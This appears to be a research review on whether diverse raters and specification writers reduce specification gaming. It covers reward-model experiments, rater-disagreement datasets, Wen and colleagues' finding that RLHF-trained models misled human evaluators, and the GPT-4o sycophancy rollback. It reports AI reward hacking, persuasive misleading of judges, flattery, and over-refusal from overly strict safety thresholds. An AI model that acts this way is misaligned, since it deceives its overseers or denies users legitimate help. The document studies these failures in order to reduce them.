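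Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. This is underspecification in the preference data, and adding raters who answer the same question cannot remove it. Asking raters how much each answer matters would help, although they could exaggerate. Giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful. However, if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the fitted scores do rank the answers correctly by average benefit, under mild conditions. The Pell Grant example breaks that assumption because opinions differ far more about one answer than about the other.

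### One score or several

The hidden context can also be the objective raters were applying. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested the models on pairs of one safe and one harmful answer to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content.

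| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of scores, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Merging the objectives created a proxy that a system could game, because enough helpfulness could compensate for harm. Suppose a harmful answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, while a refusal scores 1 and 9. The harmful answer has the higher total, 11 to 10. This can happen even if neither group of raters made a mistake.

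Developers can instead keep the objectives separate and combine them by an explicit rule. A minimum safety score of 5, for example, rules out the harmful answer however helpful it is. A developer can inspect and revise such a rule more easily than a trade-off implicit in the training data. But each score can still have loopholes, and someone has to choose the minimum. If the minimum is too high, the system may refuse harmless requests, which is why the harmlessness model's near-random accuracy on helpfulness matters. Keeping objectives separate also requires knowing which one each rater applied, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters may interpret the same instructions differently without anyone recording it.

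Their own method, distributional preference learning, does not need that information. It gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, and the range is wide when the training judgments conflict. A cautious system then compares answers by the low end of their ranges, much as a reward-model ensemble can use its lowest score. This caution was essential to the 13.4 percent in the table, because the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1 percent of the time when it used average scores.

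The experiment tested reward models on prepared pairs of answers, so it did not measure how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave. The method also treats all disagreement as a reason for caution, so it could mark down a candid answer to a contested political question along with a jailbreak. This could push a chatbot toward bland answers on the subjects where people's values differ most.

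## Surveys and experiments on the people who specify and judge

How much a diverse group can improve a specification depends on whether its members supply different information about how a system should behave and whether they notice gaming. Researchers have tested the first by watching experts write reward functions and by collecting many ratings of the same chatbot answers. They have tested the second by giving judges work whose quality the researchers already knew.

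### Experts who write rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to write a reward for an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer is to give 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

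Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward that did not express the goal. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the rewards still led to the right behavior, so a designer who checked only that layout would have missed most of the faults. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered the best state, −1 to being both, which they considered the worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Under this reward, the agent earns the most by standing at the water and drinking forever. It gets 0.3 on most steps, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

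About 83 percent of participants ranked the states in this way, and only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the agent maximizes the total. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. They also cite earlier work in which non-experts made the same mistake when they trained an agent with feedback. A panel of specialists and laypeople could therefore share the error.

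More people would still help on this task. If five such experts worked separately, at least one would write a valid reward about 96 percent of the time. But someone would have to find the valid one by testing all five rewards in the hardest layout, and would need to know that this layout mattered.

Many participants also discarded good reward functions. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. One participant replaced a reward function that scored about 138,000 with one that scored about 1,000 under the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested the reward functions with standard settings rather than each participant's own, so the discarded ones may not have been better for the agents the participants were training. Still, the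 participants' choices depended on the training setup, and a colleague who used a different algorithm could have exposed the problem.

### Who rates what as unsafe

Unlike experts writing a reward for a simple game, people who judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe may not agree on the goal. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In the more balanced of its two samples, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions. The researchers recruited similar numbers of Asian, Black, Latine and white raters across three age groups. The other sample has 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most rating projects.

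In the first sample, just over 60 percent of ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". Raters disagreed within racial and ethnic groups as well as between them. Latine raters had the highest agreement within their group on a standard index of reliability, but white raters had the highest when agreement was measured by the share who chose the most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic characteristics influence safety judgments more than others.

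Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness. The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That filter is reasonable, but it could also remove a rater who sincerely thought every conversation was safe.

The labels depended heavily on how the ratings were combined. The majority's label differed from a safety expert's for 34 percent of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" for 30 percent of all conversations, and the reverse was true for 4 percent. These experts also write the rating guidelines, so the gap may partly reflect company policy rather than harms that the crowd overlooked. A rule that counts a conversation as unsafe when at least 10 percent of raters object would label 92 percent of the conversations unsafe.

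Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety*, used the 10 percent rule to test whether a small panel catches more unsafe conversations when its members are chosen by demographic group. In a simulation on the same data, they used 50 conversations to find which group most often objected to each type of harm. For each of the other 300, they drew five raters, at least three of them from the group most sensitive to the type of harm involved, and flagged the conversation if any of the five objected. These panels caught 83.0 percent of the unsafe conversations, compared with 79.5 percent for five raters drawn at random from the same diverse pool. The targeted panels did better in 84.6 percent of 1,000 simulated runs.

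This is one of the few comparisons that hold the number of raters constant, and it favors choosing raters for what they are likely to notice, though the gain is small. A sixth randomly chosen rater would have caught between 2 and 5.6 percent more of the unsafe conversations, so targeting helped about as much as adding one person. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that were really unsafe, stayed at about 96 percent, but it had little room to fall because flagging everything would have scored 92 percent. The false alarm rate among the few safe conversations rose from about 35 to 38 percent, so some of the improvement may come from raters who object more readily rather than from special knowledge of the harm.

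Two other datasets cover more countries. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links survey answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries to their ratings of live conversations with 21 language models. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, from 2025, has nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. The researchers found that people's preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Even a diverse group of raters cannot express many of their differences when choosing between similar answers, so the team generated deliberately contrasting ones.

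All of this establishes that people give different input, but not that a system behaves better because of it.

### Public judgments and a company's rulebook

OpenAI used a survey to revise its rulebook, the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The participants, who had not read the Model Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

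Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Most of the input therefore confirmed what the company had already written, and a later survey could learn more per participant by concentrating on the subjects where people disagreed with the model. The 80 percent figure may overstate support for the written rules, because the model that applied them had earlier learned from human preference data and could have agreed with participants for reasons that are not in the text.

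OpenAI turned the largest gaps into proposals to clarify ambiguous wording or change a principle. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. A researcher read the participants' explanations and drafted changes. Separately, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher inferred from the explanations for one conversation that people wanted the system to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. Their rankings alone did not make this clear, and the automated method missed it.

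OpenAI's process was less suited to finding what only a few people know, because it concentrated on widely shared preferences and left disagreements among participants for later research. Participants also judged one conversation at a time, so they could not weigh risks that appear only at scale, such as targeted political persuasion of many users. OpenAI's internal reviewers considered those risks. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

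### Whether a stated preference is stable

Differences between raters are useful only if their ratings reflect views they would stand by. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people recruited online, who chose the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

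One participant chose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the answer they had rejected, the participant praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Other explanations matched the original choice or were too vague to match either answer. Written reasons are therefore weaker evidence of what a rater thought than they seem, which is a problem for proposals to preserve reasons along with votes. A reason that identifies a checkable fault is still useful, no matter who gives it or how they arrived at it.

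The experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because participants never made the same comparison twice. Ordinary rating projects also do not swap answers. But if people hold many of these preferences loosely, some apparent differences of viewpoint will be noise. Asking each rater to repeat a few comparisons would help separate that noise from real differences.

Wu also measured how many training labels can be wrong before anyone would notice a problem in the reward model. Reversing a random 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two models. The average gap between scores for better and worse answers, which guides later training, fell by half when about 16 percent of labels were wrong in the smaller model and about 33 percent in the larger one. Errors concentrated on close comparisons did far more damage than the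 same number of errors on easy ones. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising.

### Gaming that judges see and gaming that they miss

People can easily spot some gaming without special training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes a reward for a simulated robot, trains the robot on it and revises the reward. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots. On one suite of tasks for humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling. The robots flailed wildly, and the researchers judged all nine policies unnatural.

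The same raters were much less reliable when success depended on something a video does not show. Their ratings of task success correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on patient-care tasks. One robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. A nurse might have thought to ask about force, but would have needed a sensor reading to know how hard the robot was pressing.

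Language models can make errors hard to see even when judges have all the relevant material. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that stood in for human approval, then asked people to judge the models' work. In one task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They were also given a model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

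| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

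Approval rose in every case, while the models' correctness hardly improved. In the first row, evaluators did worse than guessing. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained than before, so they had not become lazier. The trained question-answering models gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which its faulty programs often passed.

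### A disputed result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll argue that the training was much less ordinary than Wen and colleagues had described. The software cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. A model trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

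The critics re-ran the version with the general reward model, but supplied the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the shortened passages and made only the other changes, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the version with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. In that experiment, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the result.

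*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies and that hiding the passage imitates judges who have no time to check a long document. That fairly describes some human supervision, but the experiment still does not test standard training.

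The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading, but it weakens the finding about judges less. Regardless of how the models learned to be persuasive, the evaluators accepted many wrong outputs, even though they had the full passage or could run the program and had a financial reason to reject those outputs.

### Why a varied panel may miss the same things

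The programming evaluators' judgments had a correlation of 0.49 with whether a program was correct, and of 0.63 with one another. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the correlation between evaluators would have been only about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49), so they shared many of their mistakes. Training made nine of the ten evaluators less accurate, so the result was not due to one or two gullible people. On the question-answering tasks, 71 and 76 percent of evaluators became less accurate.

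This is a shared blind spot, and it greatly reduces the value of a larger panel. After training, five programmers would all accept a faulty program 2.5 percent of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, but almost 48 percent of the time if they all ran the same few simple tests. Voting can also raise the error rate, as the jury theorem predicts. If five independent judges each accepted wrong answers at the 70.2 percent rate in the table, a majority would accept them 84 percent of the time.

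Recruiting programmers of different nationalities, ages or politics would help only if they checked programs differently. The students had little time and the code was hard to follow, and most people in that position would probably start with a few simple inputs. A specialist in breaking software might try large numbers or strange text instead. But if developers then trained the model on the specialist's approval, it could learn to pass those tests too.

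Agreement among specialists does not rule out a shared blind spot either. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), three experts in reinforcement learning labeled 2,156 episodes for reward hacking, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.847. Their labels were consistent, but an exploit that none of them recognized would have raised their agreement, because all three would have labeled the episode free of reward hacking.

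Most of the evidence that mixed expertise does better is indirect. Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill, which they list as a limitation. In the chatbot safety data, experts objected to many conversations that a majority of the crowd had passed, and the majority objected to a few that the experts had passed. Following up objections from either group would have led a developer to review more potential problems than relying on experts alone, but nobody established which of the extra objections were right. None of these experiments compared a panel of mixed expertise with an equally large panel of one kind on the same hidden exploits.

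Time may matter as much as expertise. The correct answers that Wen and colleagues used came from groups of three to five people who had read the same passages without a time limit. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) asked reviewers with at least two years in the software industry to rate how hard hacks were to detect. Hacks rated "medium" take about 15 minutes to find, which is longer than Wen and colleagues' programmers had. Those rated "very hard" take more than an hour or need expertise the reviewer does not have. A trial of mixed panels would therefore have to give every panel the same total reviewing time, or researchers could mistake the effect of extra time for an effect of diverse viewpoints.

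## Trials that build models from diverse human input

Several research teams have trained models on the judgments of varied groups. Most of this work belongs to pluralistic alignment, research on building AI systems that reflect many people's values instead of one average. Its usual aim is fair representation, so the teams measured outcomes such as bias, toxicity and user preference rather than rates of specification gaming.

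### What pluralistic alignment aims for

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) proposes three versions of pluralistic alignment, summarized in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a town is considering closing its main street to cars, and 60 percent of residents are in favor. A model could set out several reasonable positions in one answer. It could argue from a particular perspective, such as a shopkeeper's, when a user asks. Or it could match the population, supporting the closure in about 60 percent of its answers and opposing it in the rest.

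The roadmap also presents evidence that standard alignment training can narrow the range of views a model expresses. Reward models probably contribute to this. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that they favor one answer about as decisively when raters disagree as when raters agree, so training pushes a model toward a single answer in both cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews several remedies, including separate reward models for different parts of the population and methods that estimate one user's preferences from a few choices.

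Achieving these goals would not necessarily reduce specification gaming. If 5 percent of people were happy for a coding agent to fake its test results, an agent that matched the population exactly would fake them 5 percent of the time. Matching the population makes sense for questions like the street closure, where reasonable people differ.

### A constitution written by the public

A joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into technology, comes closest to a trial of diverse people writing a specification. The project builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model uses a written list of principles, called a constitution, to compare answers. These comparisons replace many of the human ratings that training would otherwise need.

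For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass on 21 starter statements and on one another's proposals, and had to vote 30 times before adding a proposal. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfill, such as reporting illegal activity, which left 275.

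To choose among these statements, the software sorted participants into two opinion groups based on their votes. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. That put the cutoff at 0.723, so a statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other would have just missed it. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

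*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, but the scoring is stricter than a simple majority. The groups had 708 and 386 members, so a statement supported by everyone in the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller would have had 75 percent support overall but a score of only 0.30. This protects the smaller group, though not a minority within either group. Like OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, the method is better at finding values people share than a loophole one person has noticed, because a rule fails if most participants pass on it.

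The team trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Outcome | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge questions | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
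| Grade-school mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were thus equally capable, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Raters slightly favored Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. This difference was only just statistically significant.

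The main benefit was lower bias. The team tested whether the models relied on stereotypes when questions left out the information needed to answer them. The public model scored as less biased in all nine categories. Its advantage was comparatively large for disability, which its constitution mentioned specifically. All nine results come from one pair of models, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate trials would be.

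On a test based on opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model's, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the public's request for impartiality made the model's answers less representative of the public.

The trial did not measure how closely either model followed its constitution or how often it gamed a task. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. The trial also cannot isolate the effect of diversity, because it compared one document from about 1,000 members of the public with one from a small group of developers, and the two groups also differed in size, expertise and how they worked.

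### Who rates and how the ratings count

Ali and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filters. Participants used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. People who rated the same answer gave different ratings in 85.3 percent of cases. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower for men than for women.

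The researchers then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different subsets of these ratings. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1. Models trained on women's ratings scored slightly lower than models trained on an equal number of men's ratings, but several technical choices had larger effects.

| Choice (lower toxicity first) | Difference in toxicity score |
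|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization or group relative policy optimization | 0.139 |
| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | 0.084 |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Women's ratings or men's ratings | 0.035 |

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces those with above-average rewards.

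Compared with the untrained models, toxicity fell by 0.242 when training used every rating, 0.229 with averaged ratings and 0.158 with majority votes. Keeping every rating produced about three times as many labels as taking one majority label per answer, which could explain some of its advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because averaging also produces one label per answer and worked almost as well. Averaging can also reflect a strong objection that a majority vote discards. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 5 have a majority label of 3 but an average that rounds to 4. Using only the answers on which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by 0.039, although this also left fewer examples for training.

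Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches improve safety, but their results support keeping disagreement in the data more clearly than they support recruiting a diverse group. They compared uniform groups of raters with each other, such as women with men, but never compared a mixed group with a uniform group of the same size.

The results also depend on who judges the trained models. Conservative and Black participants tended to rate the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did. Yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness, by 0.049 and 0.046 respectively. GPT-4o-mini gave those scores, and its standard may be closer to that of the liberal and white participants. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85 percent of the time, but they checked only 50 answers.

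Another way to preserve a minority's judgments is to give each group its own reward. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences, and proposes training the model to maximize the reward of whichever group it serves worst. Suppose 80 percent of users want short answers and 20 percent want detailed ones. Very short answers score 10 with the majority and 2 with the minority, while medium-length answers score 7 and 6. A weighted average favors the short answers, 8.4 to 6.8, but comparing each option's lowest score favors the medium ones, 6 to 2. The experiments used GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. The GPT-2 tests concerned the sentiment and conciseness of text, not specification gaming.

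The max-min rule resembles using the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models. It could block an exploit that only one group notices, if that group's ratings reflect the problem. But a group whose scores are low for everything would largely control what the model does.

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets developers decide whose judgments count after they have collected the ratings. A model learns to predict how each rater would label an item, and developers choose a mix of these simulated raters as the jury. Ali and colleagues note that modeling individuals helps recover minority viewpoints that majority voting loses. The outcome is a classifier's label, such as whether a comment is toxic. Better labels could make a reward harder to game, but simulated jurors are unlikely to catch a kind of exploit that the real raters never noticed.

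### Clinicians' knowledge in a cancer model

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested expert input as a remedy for underspecification. They used the records of 85,432 patients treated for prostate cancer to build models that predict whether a patient will be alive ten years later. Even when trained on 68,345 of these records, an ordinary model sometimes predicted a higher chance of survival for a worse tumor stage, with everything else held fixed.

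The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature should affect survival. They looked for features on which a majority agreed, discussed these with their main clinical collaborator, and settled on nine, including age, tumor stage and the level of a protein called PSA. An increase in any of the nine should never raise the predicted chance of survival. The researchers then trained a second model constrained to follow this rule. It was as accurate as the first, with an AUC of 0.77 for both.

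Vallon and colleagues varied the degree of underspecification by training both kinds of model on samples of 100 to 8,000 patients, with 300 samples of each size. With only 100 or 200 patients, the constrained models were more accurate. With more patients, the two kinds were equally accurate but made different predictions, and this difference leveled off instead of disappearing as the samples grew. Constraints that contradicted clinical knowledge reduced accuracy, so the clinicians had supplied real information, not just arbitrary restrictions.

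In a separate experiment, six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two charts showing which features had most influenced each model's prediction, and chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed. The more the two explanations differed, the more likely clinicians were to choose the constrained model (p = 0.031). Only one clinician saw each patient, so the experiment could not measure how much clinicians disagree about the same case.

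This study gives good evidence that people can fill a gap in the data without making a model less accurate. It does not directly show that their input reduced underspecification, because it reports differences between constrained and unconstrained models. Comparing the constrained models with one another would show whether the clinicians' rules made training results more consistent. The study also did not vary the mix of clinicians. They all worked in the same field, and a mistaken belief that most of them shared could have become a constraint.

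### Studies that come close to measuring the effect on gaming

No published trial appears to vary the diversity of the people who write a specification or rate the results and then measure exploit rates or overoptimization. Some studies have part of this design. Siththaranjan and colleagues made a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers by changing how it represented conflicting ratings, but they did not change the raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that a reward model designed for pluralistic preferences resisted reward hacking better than another reward model did, but this comparison did not involve a less diverse set of raters.

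The closest match uses AI judges instead of people. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, tested every panel that could be formed from five judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 mathematics problems, and each panel chose the answer with the highest average score. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could tell when a high score was undeserved.

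On the 120 final-test problems, the full panel overstated the quality of its chosen answers by 0.107 less than single judges did on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.080 to 0.139). It also chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often (0.3 to 5.8). More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than a simple average at selecting answers. However, the experiment varied the number of judges rather than their diversity, and the model that wrote the answers got only about 3 percent of them right.

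Afrin and Shihab also prove that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, their scores match those that accurate judges would give an answer two points better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends evaluating a panel by task quality and exploit transfer (whether a trick that fools one evaluator also fools others), as well as by its members' agreement. It adds that people who review a change to a prompt still need to check how the system behaves afterwards.

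### The missing experiment

Researchers could fill this gap by forming different kinds of panels from the same people. They could recruit 250 people, ten for each combination of five occupations and five social backgrounds. The occupations might include software testing, nursing and teaching. Each person would serve on one five-person panel of each of four kinds and review a different task each time.

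| Kind of panel | Occupations | Backgrounds | Number of panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Same | Same | 50 |
| Mixed background | Same | Five different | 50 |
| Mixed occupation | Five different | Same | 50 |
| Fully mixed | Five different | Five different | 50 |

The same 250 people make up all four kinds of panel, so the number of reviewers and their average skill are equal. The researchers should randomize the order of the panels so that practice does not favor one kind. A panel's best member can matter more than its average member, so the researchers should also test everyone beforehand on a separate set of exploits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) offers a way to estimate how raters' reliability varies with context, which would help separate differences in skill from differences in viewpoint.

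Every panel gets the same reviewing time and instructions. For each task, every panel also gets the same draft specification, which already has protected tests and a ban on the obvious forms of cheating. An editor who does not know the panel's type then writes two revisions. One addresses every objection that proves correct, and the other includes only changes that a majority of the panel supports. Comparing the two would show whether voting loses the benefit of a mixed panel. Both would also be compared with the unrevised draft and with a revision by an AI reviewer, which may find many exploits at much lower cost.

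AI agents then attempt the tasks. With 20 runs per revised specification, each kind of panel has 1,000 runs under each editing rule. Runs that share a specification tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than independent runs. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 513, independent runs. That is roughly enough to detect a fall in the exploit rate from 8.5 to 4.25 percent. With only 25 panels of each kind, even unlimited runs would be equivalent to no more than 500 independent runs.

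The main outcome is the exploit rate. Software should count exploits where possible, and elsewhere judges who do not know which panel worked on the specification should identify them. The tasks need unfamiliar loopholes, preferably including some that the experimenters did not plant. Researchers also need a hidden measure of task quality, because an agent that refuses every task never cheats. To measure underspecification, they could give the same specification to several separately trained models and record how much their behavior varies. They should also record false alarms, since a panel that objects to everything will catch more exploits.

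A second experiment could test panels as raters. Researchers would train a reward model on an equal number of comparisons from each panel, then optimize a language model against it with increasing strength. They could use the four measures that *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recorded every 20 training steps: the reward used in training, the score from a stronger "gold" judge, the gap between the training judge's score and the gold score, and the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the gold judge rejected.

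The gold measure must not leave out the same things as the specification. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three leading AI models check the training judge's decisions, and a criterion counts as met only if all three agree. But they apply the same rubric as the training judge, so the comparison can expose mistakes in applying the rubric but not considerations the rubric leaves out. Diverse contributors are supposed to catch those omissions, so a trial of their input would need tasks whose results can be checked independently.

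The rating experiment would also need far more work from participants. To reach the minimum of about 2,000 comparisons from OpenAI's overoptimization experiments, each member of a five-person panel would have to make 400. Across 200 panels, that would be 400,000 comparisons, about twice as many as in Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

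## Mass user feedback in deployed systems

Some deployed products collect more human judgments than any experiment could. Arena, a website where people compare AI models, reported more than 82 million votes in June 2026. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, when OpenAI gave user ratings a larger role in training it. Both cases are evidence on whether a large and varied population is enough to keep an objective from being gamed, although neither was an experiment on diversity.

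### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

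Giving user ratings more weight can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one, even if the ratings themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward gives the frank answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while the reward from user ratings gives them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 10 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 5.4. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.0 to 6.5. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the written specification was sound on this point and the reward departed from it.

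OpenAI's tests failed to detect the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. However, those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had already optimized. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

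OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release even when metrics look good, and planned a volunteer trial phase. The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

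The users came from "every culture and context", in OpenAI's words, but that variety was little help if most people enjoy being agreed with. Each person also rated only their own conversations, usually before they could know whether the advice was good. Someone the model encouraged to quit a job might give the response a thumbs-up and regret quitting a month later.

The same population also helped to expose the failure. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained that the model had become obsequious. Complaints can reveal a fault that average ratings hide, and the testers' doubts could have revealed this one before the release.

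The evidence that user ratings caused the flattery is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Public votes on chatbot answers

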